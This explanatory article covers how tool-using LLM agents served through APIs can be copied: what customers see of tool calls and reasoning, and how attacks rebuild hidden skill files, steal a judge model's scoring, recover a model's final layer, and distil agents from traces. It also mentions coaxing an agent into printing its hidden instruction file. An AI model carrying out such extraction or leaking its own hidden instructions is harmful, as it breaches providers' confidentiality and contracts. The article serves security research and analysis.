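# Copying tool use and agent abilities through an LLM API: what can be extracted and what cannot

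## How a tool-using LLM service works, and what it means to extract it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot look up today's share price, change a database record or send an email. Companies that sell access to LLMs therefore connect them to tools, which are outside programs, such as search engines, calculators and databases, that run when the model outputs a request for them. Developers usually call a model an agent if it works through a task by using tools repeatedly. Developers' software connects to the model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests and returns replies, and they pay mainly by the amount of text sent and received.

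Security researchers have long asked whether a customer can rebuild a model from its replies. Tools complicate this question because the parts of a tool-using service run in different places. Some run on the customer's computer, while others run behind the provider's interface, where the customer can observe only their effects. How much a customer can copy depends on which part they want and how much of it they can observe.

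### One sum, step by step

Take an application that gives the model a calculator, and a user who asks it for 4,817 × 2,936.

The application's first request contains the question and a tool schema, which gives the model the tool's name, description and parameters. Here the name might be `calculator`, the description "evaluates an arithmetic expression exactly", and the only parameter a string, `expression`. The provider turns this schema into text and places it in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next words. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the API inserts the schemas into the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, in a syntax on which OpenAI trained the model, and bills them as input. Anthropic does something similar for its Claude models. According to its *Define tools*, the provider's formatting instructions come first,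 then the schemas, then any system prompt the customer wrote. Even in the simplest exchange, the context therefore includes text that the provider wrote, which comes to 286 tokens (words or pieces of words) on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

The model now produces its output. It may simply answer. If it does not, it writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the arguments:

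`{"name": "calculator", "input": {"expression": "4817 * 2936"}}`

Software outside the model reads the call, does the multiplication with the calculator and gets 14,142,712. It then sends the model a second request containing the conversation so far, the result, and an identifier that ties the result to the call. With that number in its context, the model writes either the reply for the user or another call, in which case the loop repeats. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the customer's program should run the tools and continue the loop as long as the response has the stop reason `tool_use`.

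The harness is the software that manages the context, runs the calls and returns the results. The trace records the run's calls, results and any visible reasoning.

Most of what a rival might want from this exchange lies in the model's decision to write that particular call. The tool-calling policy is the model's learned way of deciding whether to call a tool, which one, with what arguments, and what to do with the result. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of tool from the writing of arguments, and shows why both matter with the example of a legal agent that has one tool for searching cases and another for searching statutes. Asked for prior cases about a company's tax dispute, the agent calls the case search with the company's name and the dispute as its query and asks for five results. It then calls the statute search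 with a vaguer query that omits the company's name. Arguments can lose much of what the user said. In another of the paper's examples, a long description of symptoms may reach a medical database as the single word "headache". Much less can be lost in a multiplication, because the expression must contain both numbers to be correct.

Whether the model calls a tool at all is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists large numbers and precision-sensitive results among the cases in which Claude runs code, and simple arithmetic among those it answers directly. The product of two four-digit numbers could plausibly fall in either group. No published threshold separates them, so a customer who wanted to find the boundary would have to send many arithmetic problems and record when Claude runs code.

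Customers can override part of this policy. OpenAI lets them require a tool call, name the tool the model must use, or forbid calls. Several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject requests that force a call and accept only the automatic setting or a ban on calls. Claude Haiku 5.5 still allows forced calls.

### Tools the customer runs and tools the provider runs

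In the calculator example, the customer runs the tool. The API returns the call and stops until the customer's software sends a result. Anthropic reports that tools of this kind, which customers write for their own purposes, make up the vast majority of its tool-use traffic. The tool backend, meaning the code, data and access rights behind the tool, stays with the customer. The model and the provider receive only the result, however the backend produced it.

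Anthropic also publishes schemas for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and the customer runs the tools. Anthropic optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used these exact tool signatures, and says that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with a custom tool for the same job. That advantage is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a customer can have the whole schema and backend and still lack it.

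When the provider runs the tools, the loop runs on the provider's servers. The customer enables web search or code execution in the request, and the model may search and read several times before the customer receives a response. According to their 2026 documentation, Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs return considerably more than the final answer, though a provider could choose to hide the intermediate steps.

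If Claude handles the sum with Anthropic's code tool, the response contains the model's command, the printed output and a return code showing whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the call and its result normally arrive together, with a shared identifier. If the model also calls one of the customer's tools in the same turn, the result from Anthropic's tool comes only after the customer has returned its own. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes the equivalent tool, a sandboxed Python environment, and the response includes an item for each call. OpenAI lists the code's output as an optional field that a customer can ask the API to include, along with the sources of a web search and the results of a file search.

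The customer sees less of a web search than of a calculation. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the customer gets the query and, for every result, the address, title and age of the page. The text of the page comes back encrypted, apart from up to 150 characters for each passage that the answer cites. Anyone can open the address and read the page, but the exact text the model worked from is harder to recover. It is harder still in newer versions of the tool, because the model first writes code to filter the results, and only a selection enters its context.

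Both companies reveal less of the reasoning between the steps. Recent models write out their reasoning as they work, which can include why they chose a tool and how they interpreted its result. No setting on Anthropic's API returns the raw text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the customer receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with the next request. The empty field is the default on Claude Opus 5.5 and most other recent models. Customers pay for every reasoning token in either case. OpenAI can also return an encrypted version, and its reasoning models require the customer to send the reasoning items back with the results of tool calls.

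For the multiplication, run once with the customer's own calculator and once with Anthropic's code tool, the views divide as follows.

| Part of the exchange | Model | Provider | Customer, own calculator | Customer, provider's code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions on tool use | Full text | Full text | Outline and token count | Outline and token count |
| Tool schema | Full text | Full text | Full text, as its writer | Type and name in the request |
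| Reasoning before the call, if any | Full text | Full text | Summary or empty field | Summary or empty field |
| Call containing 4817 * 2936 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool backend | No | Only if it runs the tool | Yes | No |
| Result, 14142712 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The customer in this table is a developer who uses the API directly. Many people instead use an agent through a product that another company built on such an API, and that company decides what to pass on. Zang and colleagues study a user in this position, who submits ordinary questions and reads final answers but cannot see the system prompt, the choice of tool, the arguments or what the tool returned.

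### The parts of an agent

*From Service Access to Capability Theft* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as A = (M, H, T, E), where M is the model, H the harness, T the set of tools and E the environment in which the agent acts. For Anthropic's code tool, the environment is a Linux container with Python 3.11, 5 GiB of memory, a fixed list of installed libraries and no internet connection. These details affect what the agent can do. For example, a model that would normally download a missing package has to find another way to get the result.

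In addition to these four, the agent has skills, K. A skill is a package of written instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads for one kind of task, such as reviewing a commercial contract or sorting security alerts. Lyu and colleagues keep K outside the tuple because skills are files that someone can take from one agent and install in another, and how well the second agent performs with them is an open question.

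The tool-calling policy, which has no letter of its own, belongs mainly to M because training produced it, but the schemas in T, the instructions in H and the procedures in K also influence it. A customer who sees an agent make a good tool call cannot tell from that call alone which of the four was responsible for it.

Lyu and colleagues define what the whole assembly can do as an average:

C(A, K) = 𝔼[V(τ)]

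Here τ is one run of agent A with skills K on a task drawn from a family of tasks, such as contract reviews. V is a check that returns 1 if the run solved the task and 0 if it did not, and 𝔼 is the expected value over the tasks in the family and random variation between runs. Capability in this sense is a success rate on a particular family of tasks, so a figure for contract reviews does not measure capability on security alerts.

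### Extraction, distillation and what counts as a copy

Extraction means querying a system to rebuild some or all of its function, or to recover its hidden contents. The security literature calls the copied service the victim. Lyu and colleagues sort earlier work by target. Model extraction uses queries to learn about a model or train a substitute for it, prompt extraction targets the hidden system instructions, and skill extraction targets the packages in K. Their own target is the whole agent's success rate.

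Distillation is a training method in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Training a student on a rival's replies is both distillation and extraction. Extraction can also happen without training a model, for example when someone works out a rival's hidden procedure from its results and writes it down as a skill file.

Researchers call this copying "stealing" because it goes against the provider's wishes and often breaches its contract. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors of hosted skills forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or use its outputs to build a competitor. Distillation itself is lawful, and developers regularly use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

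"Copying" an agent can mean quite different things. The most demanding is having the same source, meaning the same weights, code or skill files. Tsai and colleagues prove for skills that ordinary use of a service can never guarantee this. Suppose two skills differ only in material that the agent never consults, such as a stray note in a reference file. Every task then produces the same distribution of results under both, so the attacker's guess also has the same distribution under both. If the attacker names the first skill with probability p, it names the second with probability at most 1 − p. With each skill equally likely to be the real one, the chance of a correct guess is at most ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half. Better access to the traces does not help, since the unused material does not affect them either.

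The proof is sound, but it gives a provider little protection because it covers exactly the differences that don't affect the agent's work. It also assumes that the attacker only submits tasks. An attacker who persuades the agent to print its instruction file gets the text directly. Much the same ambiguity applies to the other parts of an agent. Two calculators may use different multiplication algorithms and agree on every product, and reordering the neurons within a layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes.

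A less demanding aim is for the copy to give the same output as the original on every input. This is easy to check for the calculator, where the copy must also return 14,142,712. A language model draws its words partly at random and may phrase the same answer differently on two occasions, so a faithful copy would have to reproduce the probabilities of the different replies. For a search engine, the correct output also changes from day to day.

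Most recent studies of agents require only that the copy match the victim's success rate on one kind of task. Tsai and colleagues score a reconstructed skill by its average result, with partial credit, on tasks the attacker did not use to build it. Lyu and colleagues use the stricter measure C above. Two agents with equal success rates can still behave very differently. If the victim and the copy each solve 80 tasks in 100 but have no failures in common, their outcomes differ on 40. This may not matter to a buyer who wants contracts reviewed, but the copy is of little help in predicting what the victim will do on a given contract.

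### Three levels of access

Tsai and colleagues also propose a three-level scale for how much a customer sees, which they drew up for Daydreaming, their attack on hidden skills. Each level includes everything visible at the one below. In their running example, a security company hosts an agent for sorting network alerts but keeps the agent's skill secret. The customer knows the skill's public name and one-line description, and submits an alert.

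At the Output level, the customer gets the final message and any returned files. In the example, this is a report in which the agent escalates three suspicious traffic flows, two as "beaconing" (regular contact with an outside machine) and one as a port scan. The customer can learn which alerts the agent escalates and how it describes them, but has to infer its rule for escalating them. Commercial services of this type include automated medical coding and customer support billed per resolved case.

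At the Trace level, the customer also sees the tool calls and their results. The customer can read that the agent looked for beaconing within a window of 300, found two hits, and measured a port entropy (roughly, how widely the traffic spreads over different ports) of 6.4. Those numbers are clues to the thresholds inside the skill. OpenAI's coding agent Codex provides this kind of record, letting users inspect terminal logs and test results. Vendors have good reason to show such records, because customers want to audit work they did not do themselves. But a trace does not show where a behaviour came from, since the model might have chosen that window without any skill.

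The Differential level removes much of this doubt. The customer knows the model, the harness and the tools, and can run the same alert through a matched agent that lacks the skill. In the example, the matched agent summarises the traffic and escalates nothing, so the escalation must come from the skill. In Tsai and colleagues' example deployment, the model's weights and the harness are public, and the vendor serves the skill separately, from inside an enclave (a sealed area of hardware). Agents vary from run to run, though, so a single pair of runs may differ by chance. The customer needs repeated runs before attributing a difference to the skill.

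The scale was designed for skills and does not fit a general API neatly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers can get most of a trace, but without the reasoning. They can also approximate a differential comparison for a tool by sending the same request twice and forbidding tool calls the second time. A provider cannot restrict customer-run tools to the Output level, because the customer's software must receive each call to run it.

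## How copying tool use differs from copying text

Most research on extraction concerns models that return only text. Some of it tries to recover the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

The method relies on the shape of the model's final layer, which turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is far larger than h. The Llama models of the time, for example, had 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 internal numbers. Every list of scores the model can produce therefore lies in a space of only h dimensions. Once an attacker has collected more than h lists, new ones stop adding independent directions, so counting the independent directions gives h. The same lists give the layer's matrix, up to an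 unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI's API did not return full lists of scores, but it did return probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers raise the ranking of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the full lists.

Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and OpenAI confirmed both. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach any deeper layer.

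Other researchers train a student on the victim's replies and ignore its weights. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the students did no better than their base models on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving. One student answered a technical question in ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

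Narrow imitation worked much better. When the team trained a student on about 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question, its accuracy on them quickly approached ChatGPT's. The team also found that a larger base model helped more than extra imitation data. Copiers in 2026 can start from far stronger open models, so a weak base model is less of an obstacle now.

Later methods extract more from each reply. Plain imitation trains the student to reproduce the victim's exact words. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, had the student write two answers of its own and used the victim's answer to choose between them. Training towards the victim's answer changes the probability of both, and the method reinforces the one whose probability gains more. With 64 queries to GPT-3.5-turbo, an 8-billion-parameter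 student went from 62.2% to 78.5% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Plain imitation reached 76.0%, and the victim scored 82.8%. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, the student started at 39.1% and the victim scored only 41.4%, so the student had little room to improve by copying it. Sixty-four answers are probably too few to have taught the student much physics. They more likely brought out knowledge it already had, which would fit the importance of the base model in the 2023 experiments.

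The most recent of these studies, *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), copied the ability to judge other models' answers. Developers use LLM judges to compare models and provide feedback during training. A judge may score one answer from 1 to 10, choose between two answers, or rank several. Strong judges' scores agreed with their direct choices and rankings about 89% of the time, so the attackers requested only scores and derived the comparisons and rankings from them. They favoured queries that differed from earlier ones, left the student model uncertain, or exposed biases such as a preference for longer answers.

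The students had one to two billion parameters, and the victims included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best results came against DeepSeek V4 Pro. The headline accuracy of 73.3% counts any score within one point of the victim's as correct, and the student matched the exact score 54.0% of the time. It made the same choice between two answers in 87.0% of cases and ranked three answers in the same order in about 72%. Plain imitation on randomly chosen queries reached 82.9% and 70.0% on these last two measures, so most of the method's advantage was in the scores. Against GPT-5.4, these small students matched the exact score less than 40% of the time.

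A judge is a more convenient target than an agent because the customer receives the judge's whole product, a score or a ranking, in the reply. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a coding agent that must make a program work with a new release of a library. The agent runs the tests and finds that the release removed a function. It substitutes the apparent successor everywhere, but this breaks something else, so it undoes the change and writes a small compatibility layer instead. All the tests then pass.

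Copying this agent differs from copying a judge in four ways. Its results depend on things outside the weights, the copier needs working tools, and the output may omit much of the work, all of which make copying harder. A program can also often check the result, which makes copying easier.

### Results depend on more than the weights

A judge's score depends on its weights, the prompt and some randomness. An agent's run also depends on how the environment responds. Luo and colleagues describe each step with two probability distributions, which in slightly simplified notation are:

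aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

(eₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ F(· | eₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far, and π is the agent's way of choosing its next action, aₜ. The environment is in state eₜ, and F determines its next state and what the agent observes, oₜ₊₁. Training on the agent's behaviour can teach a student π, but it cannot give the student F, which is part of the environment, such as a repository, a search engine or the stock market. A student trained only on final answers may learn to recite last month's share price when it should look up today's.

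An agent's behaviour can also depend on its memory. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that agents can keep information between sessions, so something an agent read weeks ago may affect what it does today. Two customers could therefore send the same request and get different behaviour from the same weights.

How much this hinders copying depends on F. For a calculator, F is the same everywhere and never changes, so it hardly hinders copying. A search engine's results change daily, and a copier may know nothing about what a private database contains. Tools can also make up for a weakness of text imitation. The 2023 students lacked ChatGPT's factual knowledge, but a student with a search engine can look up many facts. The student still has to learn what to search for and which results to trust.

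### The copier needs working tools

A copied judge is complete once its weights are on the copier's computer, but a copy of the coding agent also needs the copier to provide a repository, a shell and the right libraries. Without these, even perfect test commands won't work.

Training also needs these things if the student is to learn by acting. *ToolOPD* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. The task is to put a clean cup in the microwave. The agent opens the microwave at step 2 and finds a cup inside, but it keeps examining the microwave and checking its inventory until it takes the cup out at step 12. It washes the cup at step 20. A student can imitate this record, including the wasted steps, but it needs the simulator to find out what would have happened if the agent had taken the cup at step 3.

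The cost of obtaining the tools varies widely. Python is free, whereas a legal publisher's case database may be most of what its customers pay for. The copier often has the tools already, because customers who use Claude through Anthropic's API run most of the tools it calls. Needing a tool is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the tool is hard to replace and belongs to the provider or another company.

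### Much of the work may be missing from the output

A customer who receives only the coding agent's final patch sees the compatibility layer. The patch does not show the failed substitution or the decision to undo it, which explain why the agent chose this solution. Someone learning from many such patches would see what worked but few of the steps that led to it.

*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) measures the similarity of two models' replies separately from the similarity of their tool use, meaning which tools they select, in what order, and how they reuse the results. Two models can be alike on one measure and different on the other, so a student model whose replies read like its teacher's may still use tools quite differently.

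Tsai and colleagues tested how much the missing steps matter. They rebuilt the hidden skills of an agent running on Claude Opus 5, first from its final outputs alone and then from its tool calls as well, using the same tasks both times. They then installed the rebuilt skills on an agent running on another model, GLM-5.3, and gave it five new tasks.

| Skill installed on the test agent | Tasks fully solved | Individual checks passed |
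|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 56.6% |
| Rebuilt from final outputs | 40.0% | 76.4% |
| Rebuilt from outputs and tool calls | 56.7% | 80.7% |
| Original | 62.9% | 84.3% |

On full solutions, the final outputs alone gave the attackers about a quarter of the original skill's benefit, and adding the tool calls raised this to about four fifths. On individual checks, the outputs alone provided more than 70% of the benefit. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five tasks, with a handful of runs on each. Still, withholding the steps made copying harder but did not prevent it. *RedAct* (2026) treats the publication of agents' traces as a security risk because they reveal procedures that others can reuse.

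### A program can often check success

Free text is difficult to judge. In 2023, crowd workers gave high ratings to confident but inaccurate answers. Liang and colleagues also had no independent measure of quality, so they used the victim's own answers as a guide. Someone copying a coding agent can run tests to check whether a patch works, without querying the victim.

The student can practise by attempting a task many times while the copier runs the tests and trains it to favour the attempts that passed. The copier may need the victim only for some good examples to start from, or not at all. Practice can also make the student better than the victim. The measure that Lyu and colleagues use for copied agents can exceed 1, which means that the copy outperforms the victim.

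Checks can also filter examples before imitation. For one of its training sets, *ToolVision* (2026), a study of models that use tools to inspect images, collected runs from a stronger teacher model and kept the 4,257 that executed successfully and ended in a correct answer. This filter did not test whether the teacher's methods suited the student. The teacher could usually find small details without help, so it almost never used an object detector to decide where to crop an image, and the student copied this habit. Practice could correct such a mismatch, because a student that needs the detector will fail without it. *ToolOPD* combines practice and imitation through on-policy distillation, in which a student attempts tasks and receives guidance on its own attempts.

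The benefit depends on how complete the check is. In Luo and colleagues' example, a targeted test passed after the agent's first, harmful substitution, and only the full set of tests revealed the damage. A copier with just the targeted test would have rewarded the mistake. Many valuable tasks, such as advising on a contract, have no complete automatic test, while some text-only tasks do, such as arithmetic problems with a known answer. The advantage therefore comes from tasks being checkable, as many tool-use tasks are.

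Practice also makes it harder to tell how much of a student model's skill was copied. If the student learned to repair software from thousands of test results, little of that skill may come from the agent that provided its first hundred examples.

### Where a good result comes from

An agent may succeed because of its model, harness, skill file or tools. Anyone copying the agent needs to know which, because they can write a new skill file in an afternoon, but matching a better model may require a lot of training, and replacing a private database may be impossible.

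An agent's output often doesn't show whether the agent needed a skill to succeed. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, the test agent solved a purchase-planning task on every run, with or without the original skill. On a network-intrusion task, it always succeeded with the original skill and always failed without one. A customer who saw only the successful results could not have known that the skill was essential only for the network-intrusion task.

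Luo and colleagues also cite earlier findings that changing the harness but not the model can substantially change an agent's behaviour. When Tsai and colleagues tried four harnesses, success ranged from 40% to 60%, but the number of queries to the victim also varied, from 177 to 355, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. Luo and colleagues attribute competence to the complete agent working on particular tasks in a particular environment with a given budget, so a trace is evidence of that competence but does not contain it.

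The most direct way to find which part of a system caused a result is to change one part and keep the others fixed. Lyu and colleagues did something close to this. They obtained instructions that closely matched a victim's skill and installed them unchanged on a weaker agent. If that agent still did worse, missing instructions were unlikely to be the reason. Customers of a hosted service can rarely swap its parts this way.

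Attackers may not always need more than the trace to rebuild a skill. When Tsai and colleagues also gave their attackers details of the model and harness, plus matched runs without the skill, the rebuilt skills fully solved 54.4% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 56.7% they solved when the attackers had only the trace. The attackers had to use the same tasks in both cases, so the experiment does not show whether the extra information would have helped them choose better tasks.

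### Why the exact source cannot be identified

Queries cannot answer some questions about a hidden design. Tsai and colleagues' proof that attackers cannot always recover a skill's exact source also covers an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier replies. Suppose a service uses one of two designs, X or Y, that have the same public description and give the same probabilities for every possible response, whatever has happened so far and whatever task comes next. The attacker then cannot use queries to determine which design the service uses.

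1. Before the first query, the attacker's record is empty under both designs.
2. The attacker chooses a task using the record and perhaps some random choices. Since the record is the same under X and Y, each task is equally likely under both.
3. By assumption, each response to that task is also equally likely under both. The record of the first task and response therefore has the same distribution under X as under Y.
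4. The same reasoning applies to the second query, the third, and every later one.

The attacker's final guess depends only on the record and random choices, so each possible guess has the same probability under X as under Y. If X and Y are equally likely to be the real design, the attacker is right at most half the time, as in the simpler case of a single guess about two skills.

Text models have the same limitation. The attack on the last layer uses the model's scores, W·g, where W is the layer's matrix and g is the list of internal numbers it multiplies. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W with W·G and g with G⁻¹·g leaves every score unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that for a standard kind of transformer, the design behind most LLMs, an attacker who sees only the scores cannot recover W exactly.

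None of this protects what the service does, since an attacker who wrongly picks Y over X still has a design that works just as well. Any difference that matters to customers must change the responses to some task, so the attacker can in principle detect it. Tsai and colleagues' reconstruction from Claude Opus 5's final outputs reproduced only about 1 of the original skills' 104 numeric constants exactly, yet it provided most of the skills' benefit on individual checks. It did much worse when measured by fully solved tasks, where some of the missing details may have mattered.

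A limit on queries gives providers more protection than the proof does. Tsai and colleagues show that if there are M equally likely designs and each of n queries reveals at most C units of information, the attacker's chance of error is at least

1 − (nC + ln 2) / ln M

whenever this is positive. Suppose there are about a million designs (2²⁰) and each response can answer only one yes-or-no question, so that C = ln 2. After ten queries, the attacker is still wrong at least 45% of the time. At nineteen queries the bound reaches zero and guarantees nothing. A detailed report can reveal much more than one yes or no, and the attackers in these experiments typically used about 32 queries per skill. The researchers do not claim that the bound constrained them. A few dozen queries could still miss a rule that applies only in unusual circumstances, unless the attacker thinks to test for it.

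## Copying the decision to call a tool

A copier who runs the tools receives every tool call and, with enough calls and results, can train another model to use tools in much the same way. Researchers have done this since at least 2023. Most of them now copy open-weight models, which they can run themselves, so much of the evidence comes from those models. The training works the same way with a closed model, although the traces contain less of the model's reasoning.

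### The four decisions in a trace

The four decisions that make up the tool-calling policy also appear in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in its account of Toolformer, an early model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools.

Each decision shows up differently in a trace. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what $100 invested in Apple stock in 2010 would be worth by 2020. Suppose the agent has a search engine and a Python interpreter.

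- Whether to call: the trace contains a search, or the model answers from memory.
- Which tool: the call names the search engine for the share prices and Python for the arithmetic.
- What arguments: the call contains the search query or the code. A query for "Apple share price" with no dates is a valid call that will probably return the wrong price.
- What to do with the result: this has no field of its own and appears only in what the model writes next. If the first page gives only the 2010 price, a good agent searches again, and a poor one guesses the other price.

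When building a training set, a copier can easily lose the teacher's decisions not to call a tool. *SearchArt* (2026), which set out to train an agent for long web searches, discarded every run with fewer than three turns. This makes sense for an agent that will only get hard questions, but the student never sees the teacher answer an easy question immediately, so it has little chance to learn when a search is unnecessary. The students in *ToolVision* had the opposite problem, because they copied their teacher's neglect of an object detector.

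### Training a student on traces

The copier gives the teacher a set of tasks, records its runs and keeps the good ones. *SearchArt* ran each task several times and kept the runs whose final answers another model judged correct. It then dropped runs in which more than 20% of the tool calls failed or the reasoning kept repeating itself.

Keeping only successful runs also leaves relatively few long, difficult ones in the student's training data. When *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) collected 4,000 correct search traces from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the failed runs were about three times as long as the correct ones.

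The copier can give more weight to the most useful of the remaining traces. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on written maths solutions that the teacher's side had altered to hinder copying. Students that gave more weight to the most useful solutions were roughly 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than students that weighted them all equally. Nobody has shown that the gain is as large for tool-use traces, but the method needs no further queries to the teacher.

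The copier then fine-tunes the student to predict what the teacher wrote. For one trace, the loss that Kang and colleagues minimise is

L = −Σₜ log p(rₜ, aₜ | hₜ)

Here rₜ is the teacher's reasoning at step t, aₜ is its action (a tool call or the final answer), and hₜ is the task and everything that has happened so far, including earlier tool results. p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's text. The loss is small when this probability is high, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. Tool results are masked, which means the student receives them as input but is not trained to generate them, because the loss does not include their probability.

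The calculator run from earlier shows the effect. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Part of the trace | Who wrote it | Student's probability | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 4,817 × 2,936?" | User | Not needed | 0 |
| "I need the exact product." | Teacher | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Call to `calculator` with 4817 * 2936 | Teacher | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 14142712 | Calculator | 0.000001 | 0 (13.82 without the mask) |
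| "The answer is 14,142,712." | Teacher | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The loss is about 2.5 with the mask, all of it from text the student will have to write itself, and about 16.3 without it. About 85% of the unmasked loss comes from failing to guess a product that the student can compute with a calculator. Training without the mask would push the student to memorise the product. It would also teach the student to write the text that follows a call, which could encourage it to make up results. The mask helps search agents even more because a single result may be a long web page.

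*AgentTune* (2026) measured the difference by training a half-billion-parameter student on the traces of a nine-billion-parameter teacher that answered legal questions by retrieving documents. On the legal benchmark CUAD, the student scored 45.8% with the mask and 41.0% without it. Such masks are now common. *RACE* (2026), a study of agents that search with images, used one, and *Iris* (2026), a search-agent project, extended the idea to the teacher's own mistakes. When a run reached the right answer despite a redundant search or a call to a nonexistent tool, *Iris* kept the run but excluded the bad turns from the loss.

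People who copy a closed model usually can't get most of its reasoning, rₜ, a problem the next section covers. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) collected tool-use traces from GPT-5, replaced the reasoning with text from an open-weight model, and kept the calls, results and answers unchanged.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. A student model can therefore look like a close copy on single calls and still fail most long tasks.

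This calculation is too pessimistic for tasks that allow recovery. An agent that mistypes a file name gets an error message and can try again. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because one mistake may make others more likely. A student trained only on a competent teacher's runs has seen only the situations a competent agent gets into, so after its own mistake it may face a situation unlike anything in its training.

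Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get. Let ε be the student's chance of a mistake in situations the teacher would reach, and T the number of steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, every later step then goes wrong as well. The expected number of mistakes is at most

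ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is never more than T²ε, the bound that Ross and colleagues use. With ε = 0.01, the sum allows 2.1 mistakes in a 20-step task and 8.2 in a 40-step task. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected numbers would be only 0.2 and 0.4.

The bound describes a worst case, and later work has narrowed it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, as used in the formula above. They proved that the number of traces a student needs does not have to grow with the task's length, T, if the total reward has a fixed limit, as it does with a single pass-or-fail check at the end. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, the student's expected shortfall is of the order of ln|Π| / n, where n is the number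 of traces and |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn.

The proof assumes that one of those policies is the teacher's own, which is doubtful when a small model imitates a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when this assumption fails, errors can again multiply with length. A student could in principle avoid this, but the paper proves that efficient training methods can only partly prevent it. Long tasks are therefore likely to remain harder to copy than short ones, especially for small students.

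Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The algorithm runs the student, queries the teacher for the action it would take in each situation the student reached, adds those actions to the training data and trains the student again. Let u be the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The gap between the student's performance and the teacher's then grows with uTε, where T is the length of the task and ε is now the error rate in the student's own situations. If mistakes are easy to repair, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to T.

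To do this with a hosted model, the copier has to keep querying the victim throughout training. Some versions also need more than the victim's text. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the student proposes each step, the teacher accepts or corrects it, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Commercial APIs generally do not provide those probabilities in full, though open-weight teachers do.

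Reinforcement learning, the practice with automatic checks described earlier, avoids the queries. In GRPO, a common version, the student attempts the same task several times, and the training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. This gives the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which imitation doesn't directly reward. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) notes this limitation in its own first stage of training. Developers often use imitation first, so that the student can produce sensible calls, and then reinforcement learning. A student that never succeeds gives the checker nothing to reward, so the traces used for imitation can matter a lot even if they make up a small part of the training.

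### Experiments since 2023

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early experiment with a commercial teacher. The team collected 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services such as weather reports and sports results. ChatGPT wrote tasks for these APIs and solved them with real calls, going back to try another approach when one failed. The team then trained LLaMA-2 7B, an open model, on 126,486 of the successful solutions to produce ToolLLaMA.

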